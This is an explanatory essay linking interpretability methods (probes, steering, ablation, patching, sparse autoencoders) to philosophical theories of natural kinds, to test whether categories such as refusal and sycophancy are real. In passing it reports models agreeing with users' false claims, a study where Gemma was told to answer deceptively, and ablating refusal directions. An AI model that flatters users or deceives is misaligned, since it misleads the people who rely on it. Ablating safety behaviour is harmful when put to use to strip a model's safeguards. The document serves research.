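# Grounding behavioural categories of language models in mechanisms, and testing whether a category is real

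## Behaviours, mechanisms and the tools that connect them

Researchers describe the outputs of large language models with words already used for people, such as refusal, sycophancy, deception and hallucination. Each word names a behavioural category, which is a group of outputs that look alike or do similar things. Sycophancy, for example, covers both flattering a user and agreeing with a user who is wrong. The category doesn't show how the model computed the output. Two refusals may come from the same process inside the model or from unrelated ones, and if they are unrelated, a remedy that works on one may do nothing for the other. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which processes produce an output by measuring and altering the numbers inside a model while it runs.

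Suppose one user writes that 7 + 5 = 12 and asks the model for its answer, and another writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks the same. The model outputs 12 and 5. Both replies repeat the user's figure, so judged on that alone, both would count as agreement. The model may have calculated the first answer, in which case it would have output 12 whatever the user wrote. The second answer seems to depend on the user's claim, particularly if the same model outputs 6 when nobody has suggested a figure. Or a single tendency to repeat the user may have produced both answers, and the first was correct only because the user was. The transcripts alone don't show which explanation is right. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, built a set of 8,000 arithmetic items and several sets of factual claims for experiments that could distinguish between these explanations.

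### Two ways to define a behaviour

Their definitions use the user's claim c, the model's answer y and the correct answer y*. Genuine agreement is y = c = y*, and sycophantic agreement is y = c ≠ y*. These definitions are behavioural because anyone with the transcript and an answer key can apply them. A mechanistic definition classifies an output by the process that produced it. Sycophantic agreement might then mean any answer in which the user's claim displaced a result that the model had already computed, and a researcher would have to examine the model's internal computation to apply that definition.

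*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a mechanism as the organisation of a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text), or of the operations on them, that together produce a particular behaviour. Philosophers of science use the term similarly, for a set of parts and activities whose organisation brings about some phenomenon.

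Behavioural definitions are easy to apply, and they remain usable when the causes of a behaviour are unknown or misunderstood. Chemists who explained fire by the release of phlogiston were wrong about combustion but could still identify which things were burning. A behavioural definition is also the right one when the output itself is what matters. For example, knowing which part of a model produced a wrong sum does not help a user who acts on it.

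A correct mechanistic definition is worth the effort because it helps predict behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs on a test may compute them in quite different ways, one by a method that also works on new inputs and one by a shortcut that does not. Someone who knows the mechanism can predict where the behaviour will generalise and where it will fail.

Behavioural and mechanistic approaches depend on each other. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object to treating them as rivals. The search for a mechanism starts from a careful description of a behaviour, and odd failures in edge cases help to rule out candidate mechanisms before anyone examines the model's internals.

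### What goes on inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to the running vector:

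h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so at any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything added so far. The residual stream at the last token of a sentence can hold information about the whole sentence, so experimenters often measure it there.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix (the unembedding matrix) to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 1 the model uses the probabilities unchanged, and lower values make the most likely tokens even more likely. One prompt can therefore yield different outputs on different runs, so experimenters compare token scores directly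 or sample many times. Vennemeyer and colleagues wanted to exclude questions the model couldn't answer from their study of agreement, so they asked each question neutrally and drew 50 answers at temperature 1. They kept a question only if at least 80 per cent of the answers were correct and the correct answer was also clearly more probable than the most probable alternative.

### Finding a direction

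The simplest way to look for a behaviour in the activations is to collect texts in which it occurs and texts in which it does not, run the model on all of them, record the residual-stream vector h at one layer and one token position, and subtract the averages:

w = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

This is the difference-in-means direction, the average activation when the behaviour is present minus the average when it is absent. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two texts with the behaviour give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two without it give (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so w = (3, 4).

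The score of an activation h along w is the dot product h·w, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The texts with the behaviour score 32 and 46, and those without it score 15 and 13. Researchers measure how well such scores separate two groups with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen text with the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, as in this example. If a new text without the behaviour had the activation (4, 7), it would score 40. Five of the six pairs would then be in the right order, and the AUROC would fall to 0.83.

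The choice of token position matters a lot. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Vennemeyer and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.98 across two datasets from the last token of the response, but 0.62 from the token two places before it.

A probe tests whether a classifier trained on labelled examples can recover the property from the activations. A linear probe has the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, training sets the weights W and the offset b, and g turns the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property, W is a single row, so the probe also supplies a direction. Unlike a difference of means, a probe is fitted to reduce prediction error, and it may do so by using something other than the property. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard worry that a probe can reach high accuracy by memorising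 which words go with which label. The usual check is a control task, in which the researcher assigns random labels to words and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. If that probe does nearly as well, the original accuracy is weak evidence that the model encodes the property.

With two directions in hand, a researcher can ask whether they are nearly the same one. Cosine similarity measures the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

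cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, the direction (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with (4, 3) and 0 with (4, −3). A low value between the directions for two behaviours suggests that the model encodes them separately, but it does not show that the model uses them separately when it produces text.

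All of this assumes that the model encodes the property as a straight line in activation space. Barez and colleagues review a good deal of support for this and several counterexamples, including properties that lie along curved surfaces. They treat the assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings.

### Changing the activations

Steering tests whether a direction has any influence on what the model does. The researcher adds a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs, then lets the remaining layers proceed:

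h′ = h + αw

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. Take an activation h = (2, 1), whose score along w = (3, 4) is 10. With α = 1 it becomes (5, 5) and its score rises to 35. With α = −1 it becomes (−1, −3) and its score drops to −15. The researcher then has to test whether the text changes to match. If adding a flattery direction produces flattery, that direction can influence flattery. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more, since the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

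Ablation asks the converse: does the behaviour need this direction? The researcher rescales w to unit length, calls the result r, and removes from the activation whatever lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

In the example w has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). For h = (2, 1) the product h·r is 2, and subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6). This vector's score along r is zero, and the part of h at right angles to r is unchanged. If the behaviour disappears after this subtraction, the direction mattered to it. A behaviour that persists is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same output by another path. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies both formulas to refusals, therefore treats them as tests of whether a direction is relevant, not as proof that the model produces the behaviour through it.

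In activation patching, which doesn't require a direction, the researcher runs the model on a source input and saves the activations, then runs it on a target input, replacing the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones. If the output shifts towards the source's output, the activations at that place carry something the model uses. In the subtraction example, the source could be the prompt in which the user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, and the target could be the same prompt with 6 as the claimed answer. A convenient measure of the shift is how much the patch changes the score of the token "5" minus the score of the token "6". By patching one layer, head or token position at a time, the researcher can map where the user's claim takes effect.

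Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that people also use the term for setting activations to zero or adding noise to them. They prefer to use values from a real second input (which some authors call an interchange intervention), because the model could have produced those activations itself. The choice of second input also determines which effect is tested. For example, swapping in activations from a prompt with a different claim tests the effect of the claim, but using a prompt with a different sum does not.

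### Sparse autoencoder latents

The methods above start from a behaviour that the researcher has already named. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone. The motive is a hypothesis called superposition, according to which a model encodes many more features than its vectors have coordinates, by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. A single coordinate then responds to several unrelated things and is hard to interpret. The autoencoder is a separate, small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

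h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … with most of the z's equal to zero

In the original version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the z's. A larger λ forces more of the z's to zero. A latent is a dictionary entry together with its coefficient z. Researchers label a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active, and they can then steer with its direction or ablate it, as they would any other direction.

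Labels for sparse autoencoder latents can be misleading. A latent that seems to respond to words starting with S may not activate on "short", because a more specific latent for "short" activates instead. A larger dictionary may split one latent into several, and retraining from a different random start can give a substantially different set. Sparse autoencoders also do not always improve on simpler methods. Mueller and colleagues found their latents no better than a model's raw coordinates for locating the variables that its computation depends on. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which the latents do not consistently beat simple linear methods at probing.

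### Information that is readable and information that the model uses

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that any later layer uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) provides an unusually clear example, because its task is sequences of nested brackets, for which the correct procedure is known. Probes could read three quantities from the models: nesting depth, distance, and the identity of the bracket that had to close next. Ablating the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the attention link to the bracket that had to close next made performance collapse.

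Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap in a full-sized language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave it factual statements and instructed it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". They ranked sparse autoencoder latents once by how closely each aligned with an existing truth probe, and once by how strongly the difference between the "True" and "False" scores responded to each. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Ablating latents from this shared set flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Ablating latents that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 per cent.

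Some of that difference is expected, because the shared latents had already passed a test of influence on the answer. The difference also narrowed, to 12 per cent against 8.5 per cent, when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on one half of the data and ablated them on the other. Even so, a latent's alignment with the probe poorly predicted its effect on the answer.

Activations can also affect a model's output when probes recover little from them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a transformer that counts objects in simple images. They took an image with two objects and a copy with one removed, then patched the activations of the shared object from the first image into the model's run on the copy. In the middle layers this changed the count from 1 to 2, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations. In the final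 layers probes recovered the count from the same kind of position with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching there changed nothing. The study used one small image model and artificial pictures, so it is weak evidence of how common this pattern is in language models. It does show that probe accuracy alone cannot establish whether a component is involved in a behaviour.

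## What it means for a category to be real

Suppose a researcher patches activations and finds that one component of a model takes part in fifty refusals, all to questions about weapons. The finding is much more useful if it also holds for refusals that nobody has examined, such as a refusal to diagnose a rash. Philosophers call a category projectable when people can apply what they learn about some members to the others. Copper is projectable, because a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample knows it for every other pure sample. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, mentions a category at the other extreme, animals born on a Tuesday. Studying a hundred such animals would support no conclusion about the next one beyond what holds for animals in general.

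A long run of matching cases does not make a category projectable. *Natural Kindness* (Slater, 2014) repeats an example in which an unbiased roulette wheel lands on red fifty times in a row. The run gives no reason to expect red on the next spin, because the spins are independent. The fifty refusals could mislead in a similar way if the researcher happened to choose prompts that this component handles.

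A natural kind is a category that reflects structure in the world, not just how people label things. Most theories of natural kinds try to explain why only some categories are projectable, meaning that what we learn from observed members can be extended to new ones.

### Clusters of properties and what causes them

An older theory, essentialism, explains projectability by an essence that every member of a kind shares. For example, anything with the molecular structure H₂O is water, and that structure explains why samples of water behave alike. Essentialism fits chemistry fairly well but biology badly, because a species seems to have no internal property that could serve as its essence. In the late 1980s the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser account, which many philosophers of biology now accept. He described natural kinds as homeostatic property clusters, each defined by a set of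 properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that cause them to.

The word "often" allows for exceptions. In *Scientific kinds* (2014), Ereshefsky and Reydon give the example of dogs, which tend to have four legs, two eyes and one mouth. A dog that has lost a leg is still a dog, because no single property in the cluster is required. Some individuals have so few of the properties that nobody can say whether they belong, and Boyd accepted such borderline cases as a fact about nature.

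The clause about mechanisms excludes properties that occur together by coincidence. Dogs' properties occur together because dogs share ancestors, develop in similar ways and live in similar conditions. "Homeostatic" comes from physiology, where it describes processes such as the regulation of body temperature. Here it means that something keeps the properties together. Boyd used "mechanism" broadly. Onishi and Serpico (2021) note in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* that it could be one cause or several, inside or outside the members of the kind.

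Boyd also distinguished programmatic definitions, which give the role a category plays in some inquiry, from explanatory definitions, which give the properties and causes that allow it to play that role. Medicine has many examples of moving from the first kind to the second. De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026), argues that the disease process in the body is a mechanism that explains why certain symptoms, biological signs, responses to treatment and prognoses tend to occur together.

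Most behavioural categories of language models have only programmatic definitions so far. Refusals would be a kind in Boyd's sense if an apology, a stated reason and resistance to rephrasing usually occurred together and something caused them to. The cause could be a component that is active in every refusal. On Boyd's broad usage, it could also be training that rewarded replies with all three features. In that case, several unrelated components might now produce those features.

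### Splitting and lumping

Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, considered Boyd's account with "mechanism" restricted to its narrower meaning of organised parts and activities. Two rules for revising categories then follow. The first is to split a cluster into one kind per mechanism if several mechanisms explain it. The second is to lump two supposedly different kinds together if one mechanism explains both. Onishi and Serpico say a psychiatrist following these rules would divide schizophrenia if it turned out to have two mechanisms behind it, and would merge major and minor depression if they turned out to share one. The revised categories should be better guides to prediction and treatment.

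Philosophers have applied both rules to memory. Michaelian argues in *Is memory a natural kind?* that memory as a whole is not a natural kind, because different memory systems define different kinds of memory. Others argue that remembering an event and imagining one belong to a single kind because the same cognitive system underlies both, a position set out in *Interpreting Continuism as a Mechanistic Thesis*. The two proposals are compatible, and together they would split up the everyday category of memory and group memory for events with imagination. Sycophancy could turn out the same way. Agreeing with a user's false claim might share a mechanism with repeating a false claim from a retrieved document, which nobody calls sycophancy, while flattery might have a different mechanism.

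Craver doubts that the rules can settle such questions objectively, because human interests affect which mechanisms people choose to define a kind, when they count two mechanisms as the same type, and where they decide one mechanism ends and another begins.

The choice of mechanism matters because causes and clusters do not always correspond one to one. Onishi and Serpico distinguish the history that produces a mechanism from the mechanism that directly produces the properties. Different histories can lead to the same mechanism, and one history can lead to several, as in late-stage syphilis. In a language model, training corresponds to the history and computation to the mechanism. A model might learn to agree with users partly from human raters who preferred agreeable answers and partly from agreeable forum posts, yet use a single set of components to produce the agreement. Someone choosing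 training data would then have to address both sources, while someone repairing the finished model would have to change only that one set of components.

Deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type leads to a regress, which Slater illustrates with liver cells. On the mechanism-based view, cells in two people's livers belong to one kind because the same type of mechanism maintains them. But each body has its own mechanism, so something must make the two mechanisms the same type. If that is a deeper type of mechanism, we have to ask what makes the deeper mechanisms the same type. If they are the same type because they have the same types of parts and activities, someone has to classify the parts and activities.

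Defenders of property clusters have an answer to the strict form of the splitting rule, which would split every cluster that has several mechanisms. On Boyd's account, a kind can rest on a set of mechanisms that work together. For biological species, he lists interbreeding, reproductive isolation from other groups, shared selection pressures and constraints on development. The strict rule would therefore break up the species that Boyd took as central examples of kinds.

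I find the distinction easiest to see in terms of what an ablation would do.

Splitting the category of refusals is justified if one component produces refusals about weapons and a different one produces refusals about medicine, because removing the first would leave the medical refusals in place. There is no reason to split it if every refusal needs one component to detect harm and another to turn the detection into a refusal, since removing either would stop all refusals. Neuroscientists have often split a kind merely because each instance of it involves two separable systems. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (Craver, 2004) explores the limits of that inference.

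### Three problems that depend on one another

Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty when they use brain mechanisms to decide which mental capacities people have. *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022) divides this difficulty into three problems.

The operationalization problem is how to justify the claim that a task measures a given capacity. In the stop-signal task, people press a key when they see a face unless a signal tells them not to. In the Simon task, they may have to respond with the left hand to something on the right. Psychologists use both to measure response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action, but the Simon task could equally measure the ability to choose between responses. Researchers can observe the capacity only through tasks, so agreement between two tasks is reassuring only to someone who already thinks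 they measure the same thing. Psychologists discuss this worry as a question of construct validity.

Tests of language models raise the same problem. A researcher might test a model for sycophancy by stating a wrong sum and asking for the answer, and then test it again by asking for an opinion of the user's poem. A researcher who averages the two results into a sycophancy score has assumed that both tests measure the same tendency.

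We could compare the mechanisms behind two tasks to decide whether they belong to the same category, but the answer would depend on how much detail we included. Francken and colleagues cite a study in which memorising word lists and recalling childhood events activated partly different brain regions, although researchers use both as tests of remembering. No two brains, or even two moments in one brain, are physically identical. The abstraction problem is deciding how much of this difference to ignore. Ignoring too little makes every instance its own kind, while ignoring too much groups together mechanisms that work differently. Lodestones, ceramic magnets and electromagnets all attract iron, but their magnetism arises in different ways, so they count as one kind only if the description leaves out those differences.

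Language models have different weights and often different numbers of layers, so they cannot refuse by the same mechanism if it is described one attention head at a time. Most of them might share a mechanism described as "detect a harmful request, then write a refusal". This coarse description is useful for predicting how the next model will behave, though someone editing a single model would want the detailed one.

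The boundary problem is deciding which parts belong to a mechanism and which are background conditions. An electromagnet needs a power supply and its pull varies with temperature, but neither is obviously part of the magnet. Neuroscientists usually handle this by comparing brain activity during a task with activity during a control task, so the choice of control affects what they count as part of the mechanism.

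Experiments on refusal also depend on the choice of control prompts. If the controls are harmless, harm detection differs between them and the refused prompts, so it will appear to be part of the refusal mechanism. If the controls are harmful requests that the model answered, harm detection may be common to both sets and drop out of the comparison.

Francken and colleagues call the result a cycle of kinds. Researchers compare mechanisms to find out whether two tasks measure the same capacity. For this they need a level of abstraction and a boundary for each mechanism, and both depend on the capacity they want to explain. But they identify that capacity through tasks, which brings them back to the question of whether the tasks measure the same capacity.

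The cycle need not be vicious, because researchers can return to different tasks from the ones they started with. For example, one group proposed that expectations help people to see a noisy image because the brain suppresses the expected signal, while another proposed that the brain sharpens it. A third group then designed a new experiment, which favoured sharpening. The study of temperature progressed in a similar way, from the feeling of heat to instruments that could correct that feeling. For refusals, a researcher might find that some depend on a harm-related direction and others do not, then write prompts that separate the two groups and look for differences in behaviour that the original test had missed. Francken and colleagues conclude that mechanisms alone cannot determine the categories and that neuroscience also needs careful work on behaviour.

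### Stability without mechanisms

Slater would remove mechanisms from the definition of a natural kind because they are neither sufficient nor necessary. They are not sufficient because a mechanism can be unreliable. A thermostat is a model of homeostasis, but it will not keep a room at a steady temperature if its wiring is faulty. Two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, show why mechanisms are not necessary. They look almost identical but do not interbreed, so interbreeding cannot explain why they remain alike. They may simply have inherited the same traits, and nothing has since made those traits diverge.

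What matters for inference, on Slater's view, is that the properties are "cliquish". If five friends usually go about together, seeing three of them at the mall is good evidence that the other two are there. Write φ for the whole cluster of properties and φᵢ for some part of it. The cluster is cliquishly stable when, for many such parts and for any individual x,

p □→ (φᵢ(x) ⇒ φ(x))

The arrow ⇒ means "makes probable", and p □→ means "if p were the case, it would still be true that". The formula therefore requires that part of the cluster would still be good evidence for the rest if circumstances changed as p describes. Slater also requires this to hold when one supposition is added to another.

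The suppositions must be consistent with the laws of nature and relevant to the inquiry. A doctor needs to know whether a heart attack would have been milder if treatment had come sooner, but not whether it would have been milder if humans had evolved differently. A category can therefore be a natural kind for one field and not for another. A company running a fixed model needs its generalisations about refusal to hold across new phrasings and languages. A researcher who wants to predict how the next model will behave also needs them to hold after retraining, which is a harder condition to meet.

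Onishi and Serpico reply that stability is not enough to support some scientific inferences, which depend on knowing the underlying process. This objection is important for language models because a stable cluster may show which outputs will occur together, but it is little help in predicting what will happen after someone ablates a component or fine-tunes the model. The intervention may disturb whatever kept the cluster stable.

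Muhammad Ali Khalidi has proposed, as a compromise, that natural kinds are highly connected nodes in causal networks and need not have mechanisms in the narrow sense. Onishi and Serpico find that this reintroduces human interests, as Craver's mechanisms did. They conclude that no satisfactory account of natural kinds can remove those interests completely.

### Categories defined by what their members do

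Ereshefsky and Reydon object that the cluster account leaves out many categories that successful sciences use. Microbiologists commonly place bacteria in one species when their DNA is about 70 per cent similar on a standard test, along with other criteria. They chose the threshold because it gives stable, easily identified groups, and using it requires no claim about causes. Other categories include members that differ in regular ways. A caterpillar and a butterfly can belong to one species, as can males and females with quite different bodies. Refusals might likewise take one regular form in conversation and another when a model is operating software, and still be one category.

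Functional kinds are the most important omission for the study of behaviour. Their members have the same role or effect, whatever they are made of. Spiders and wolves are both predators, for example, though they catch their prey by very different means. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation when different structures or mechanisms can perform the same function. An ecologist can still predict that removing a predator will affect the numbers of its prey.

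Some functional categories also depend on things outside their members. Khalidi argues in *Cognitive Ontology* that scientists often define cognitive kinds by a thinker's environment and history, and neural kinds by what is inside the brain, so the two sets of categories cut across each other. Hallucination depends on facts outside the model if it means producing a false statement. A model asked to name a country's president might carry out the same computation before and after an election, giving a true answer the first time and a hallucination the second, and its activations alone could not reveal the difference.

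The argument against relying on function is that members of a category with different mechanisms may behave alike only in familiar conditions. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to slight movements of the questioner's head. Grouping Hans with people who can add would have led to the wrong prediction that he could still answer when the questioner was out of sight. Functional categories are better for predicting effects than for predicting what will happen in new conditions or which repairs will work.

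Ereshefsky and Reydon do not accept every category that scientists happen to use. They propose three conditions for a system of classification:

- its rules for sorting things must serve its stated aims
- its principles must be open to empirical test
- it must keep producing successful new classifications, or extending old ones, at least as well as its rivals do.

Phlogiston theory was testable but failed its tests. A scheme for sorting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its restrictions) could satisfy all three without any claim about mechanisms, as long as it kept helping testers classify new attacks.

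### Whose purposes count

If whether a kind is natural depends partly on people's interests, there is a risk that any category could qualify. Franklin-Hall imagines someone whose only aim is to pick out a group of three ceiling fans and a particular geranium. If everyone shared that aim, a theory that defines natural kinds as just the categories that serve people's aims would have to accept the group as a natural kind.

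Franklin-Hall's solution is to count a category as natural if it serves actual inquirers well and would also serve most inquirers with somewhat different scientific aims and abilities. She calls these categories bottlenecks, because many different purposes lead to them. Neurons are an example, since they help explain many behaviours in many animals. Refusal would be a good candidate if the same grouping of behaviours worked best for developers reducing needless caution, testers looking for jailbreaks and researchers studying activations.

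Franklin-Hall also argues against the stricter view that natural kinds are wholly independent of people. Scientists' choice of categories depends partly on what they want to explain. For instance, ecologists sort animals into predators and prey, while evolutionary biologists sort the same animals by descent. If the true kinds had nothing to do with such interests, it would be a remarkable coincidence that scientists had found them.

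In *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, Chakravartty (2022) agrees that an account of kinds can defensibly include human interests, but argues that such an account is not realism in the traditional sense. Slater is less troubled by this. Once a field has settled its aims, it is a factual question whether certain properties cluster reliably enough to serve them, and the field can get the answer wrong.

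### Three senses of "real"

For language models, much of this disagreement becomes manageable if people who call a category real also say what it is good for. Three senses of "real" are useful, and each is a matter of degree.

A category is **predictive** if findings about some of its members reliably hold for others, over a stated range of conditions. This is close to Slater's stability and requires no knowledge of mechanisms. A category is more predictive when predictions based on it are more accurate and hold across a wider range of prompts, languages and settings.

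A category is **causally unified** if the same mechanism, or the same set of cooperating mechanisms, produces its members. The claim needs a stated level of abstraction and boundary, for the reasons Francken and colleagues give. Unity is partial when a shared mechanism accounts for only some of the members, or only one step in producing them. This sense of "real" matters most for planning interventions, because changing a shared mechanism should affect all the behaviours that depend on it.

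A category is **stable across models** if its predictive value or its causal unity recurs in models of other sizes, from other developers or with other training. One can recur without the other. For example, refusals might follow the same pattern in ten models, so that a test designed for one model works on all of them. If the components that cause refusals differ between those models, a repair developed on the first could still fail on the other nine.

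## What evidence would show that a category is real

Suppose a researcher believes that refusals to help with weapons and refusals to give medical advice form one category, and has found a direction or component that matters in the weapons refusals. If the belief is right, several experiments should succeed. Here they are, roughly from the easiest to pass to the hardest:

1. A probe trained on weapons refusals also detects medical refusals.
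2. Ablating what the researcher found in the weapons refusals makes medical refusals rarer too.
3. Steering with it changes how often the model refuses but has little effect on outputs that only resemble refusals.
4. Activations taken from a weapons refusal do the same job when the researcher puts them into a run on a medical question.
5. Knowledge of the mechanism allows correct predictions about requests that nobody has tried.

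Ablation, steering and swapping test whether the category is causally unified, and prediction experiments test whether it is predictive. The researcher has to repeat these experiments on other models to learn whether either property holds across models.

These predictions can fail only if the researcher decides beforehand what counts as a fair test. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not affect A. Omar does something that sets B to 5, and A changes too. Sofia replies that Omar must have also intervened on A, and she accepts the experiment only when a later attempt gives the result she predicted. Under that rule, no result could show that she was wrong. A researcher whose ablation leaves medical refusals intact could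 likewise decide that the ablation wasn't clean. Researchers can help prevent this by fixing the layer, the token position, the rule for counting refusals and the smallest effect that counts as a pass before they run the experiment.

### Probes that transfer

In a transfer test, the researcher fits a probe to one subtype and tries it on another. The researcher then compares the score with chance (an AUROC of 0.5) and with the probe's score on new examples of its own subtype. If a probe fitted to weapons refusals scores 0.95 on new weapons refusals and 0.93 on medical refusals, the model encodes something that both subtypes have in common.

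A probe that transfers from one subtype of refusal to another may be detecting something other than refusal. Both sets might contain apologies, for example, so the researcher should also test the probe on apologies in which the model goes on to help. If the probe fails to transfer to medical refusals, the researcher should train another probe on medical refusals at the same layer. If that probe can't detect them either, the property isn't readable at that layer, and the failed transfer doesn't show whether the subtypes share it.

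Even a perfect transfer is limited evidence. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent a feature:

- the state carries information about the feature
- the system can exploit that information
- exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature
- the state plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

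A successful probe shows only that the state carries the information.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an early transformer, to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Using probes, they could read the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location they examined. But when they swapped activations between inputs, only a few locations affected the answer in the way that relation should.

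### Ablation and dissociation

If ablating a direction found in weapons refusals also removes medical refusals, both kinds of refusal seem to depend on that direction. The researcher still has to show that the model can do other things normally, because an ablation that damages the whole model will reduce every behaviour. If medical refusals remain, either they do not depend on the direction or the model has a backup mechanism for producing them.

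An intervention that damages one behaviour and spares another produces a single dissociation. This doesn't establish that the two behaviours have separate mechanisms, because one may just need more of a shared resource. Suppose weapons refusals require a harm signal of at least 8 units, and medical refusals require at least 3. Damage that reduces the signal from 10 to 5 will stop the weapons refusals and leave the medical ones, although both depend on the same signal.

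A double dissociation also includes the reverse result. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the classic case, in which damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech but not understanding it, and damage to Wernicke's area does the reverse. In the refusal example, no level of the harm signal could stop medical refusals while sparing weapons refusals, so a second intervention with that effect would rule out the single-signal explanation.

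*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short general proof. Suppose a single process of strength p drives two measures, C = f(p) and D = g(p), and neither measure falls when p rises. If C is lower in condition 1 than in condition 2 but D is higher, then p must be lower in condition 1 to explain C and higher to explain D. It cannot be both, so no single process of this type explains the data.

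The proof assumes that the process moves both measures in the same direction. A single "caution" signal that increased refusals and reduced flattery could produce a double dissociation. Kadlec and van Rooij recommend looking for a stronger pattern, which the psychologists Dunn and Kirsner called the reversed association, where the two behaviours rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. This pattern is enough to infer at least two processes, because one signal cannot produce both kinds of change if each behaviour responds to it in a consistent direction.

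Two processes can share nearly all their components and still dissociate in both directions, as Chater points out in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*. For example, two subtypes of refusal might have nineteen components in common and one each of their own. Ablating each subtype's own component would give a perfect double dissociation, and a researcher who stopped there would miss the nineteen shared ones. Further tests are easier in artificial networks, because the experimenter chooses what to damage. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied the inference from double dissociation to separate processes by damaging small networks trained on two tasks.

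Comparing the damage to two behaviours also requires comparable scales. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes an experiment on whether ablating single attention heads and layers affects a language model's comprehension and production differently. The experiment controlled for overall severity by measuring how far each ablation shifted the model's next-token probabilities, but the study still withdrew its index for comparing the two kinds of damage because the index depended on how each score was scaled. Similarly, a 20-point drop in refusals may not be as much damage as a 20-point drop in flattery.

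In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran ablations in both directions between pairs of 46 tasks. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. For each task, they selected the 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons that they estimated mattered most. They then replaced those neurons' activations with values from an altered version of the problem and tested the model on each of the other 45 tasks, giving 2,070 ordered pairs. Averaged over six models, accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 per cent when they did not.

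The pattern held in both directions for every domain, but more strongly in some than in others. Ablating the neurons for one language task reduced accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 per cent and on the remaining domains by less than 0.5 per cent. For social reasoning, the figures were 7.9 and 2.0 per cent. Han and colleagues checked whether shared vocabulary could explain the groups by testing GPT-2, a small early model that can't do the reasoning tasks. It separated language from the other domains but did not separate the three types of reasoning from each other.

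I would call these four domains partly unified. The most important neurons for two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average. That is over four times the overlap between domains, but most of these neurons were still not shared, so each task may also have many mechanisms of its own.

### An invented case with three subtypes

The numbers in this example are invented. A model shows three subtypes of a behaviour, A, B and C, each on 80 per cent of the prompts designed to produce it. Probes transfer between A and B with an AUROC of 0.90, but a probe trained on A scores only 0.55 on C. Ablating A's direction reduces the rates of A and B to 10 per cent each and the rate of C to 72 per cent.

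A and B pass both tests. The score of 0.55 on C is close to guessing, and the ablation lowered C by only a tenth (8 of 80 points), compared with seven-eighths for A and B (70 of 80). If ablating a random direction also lowers C by about 8 points, then C's small drop is not specific to A's direction.

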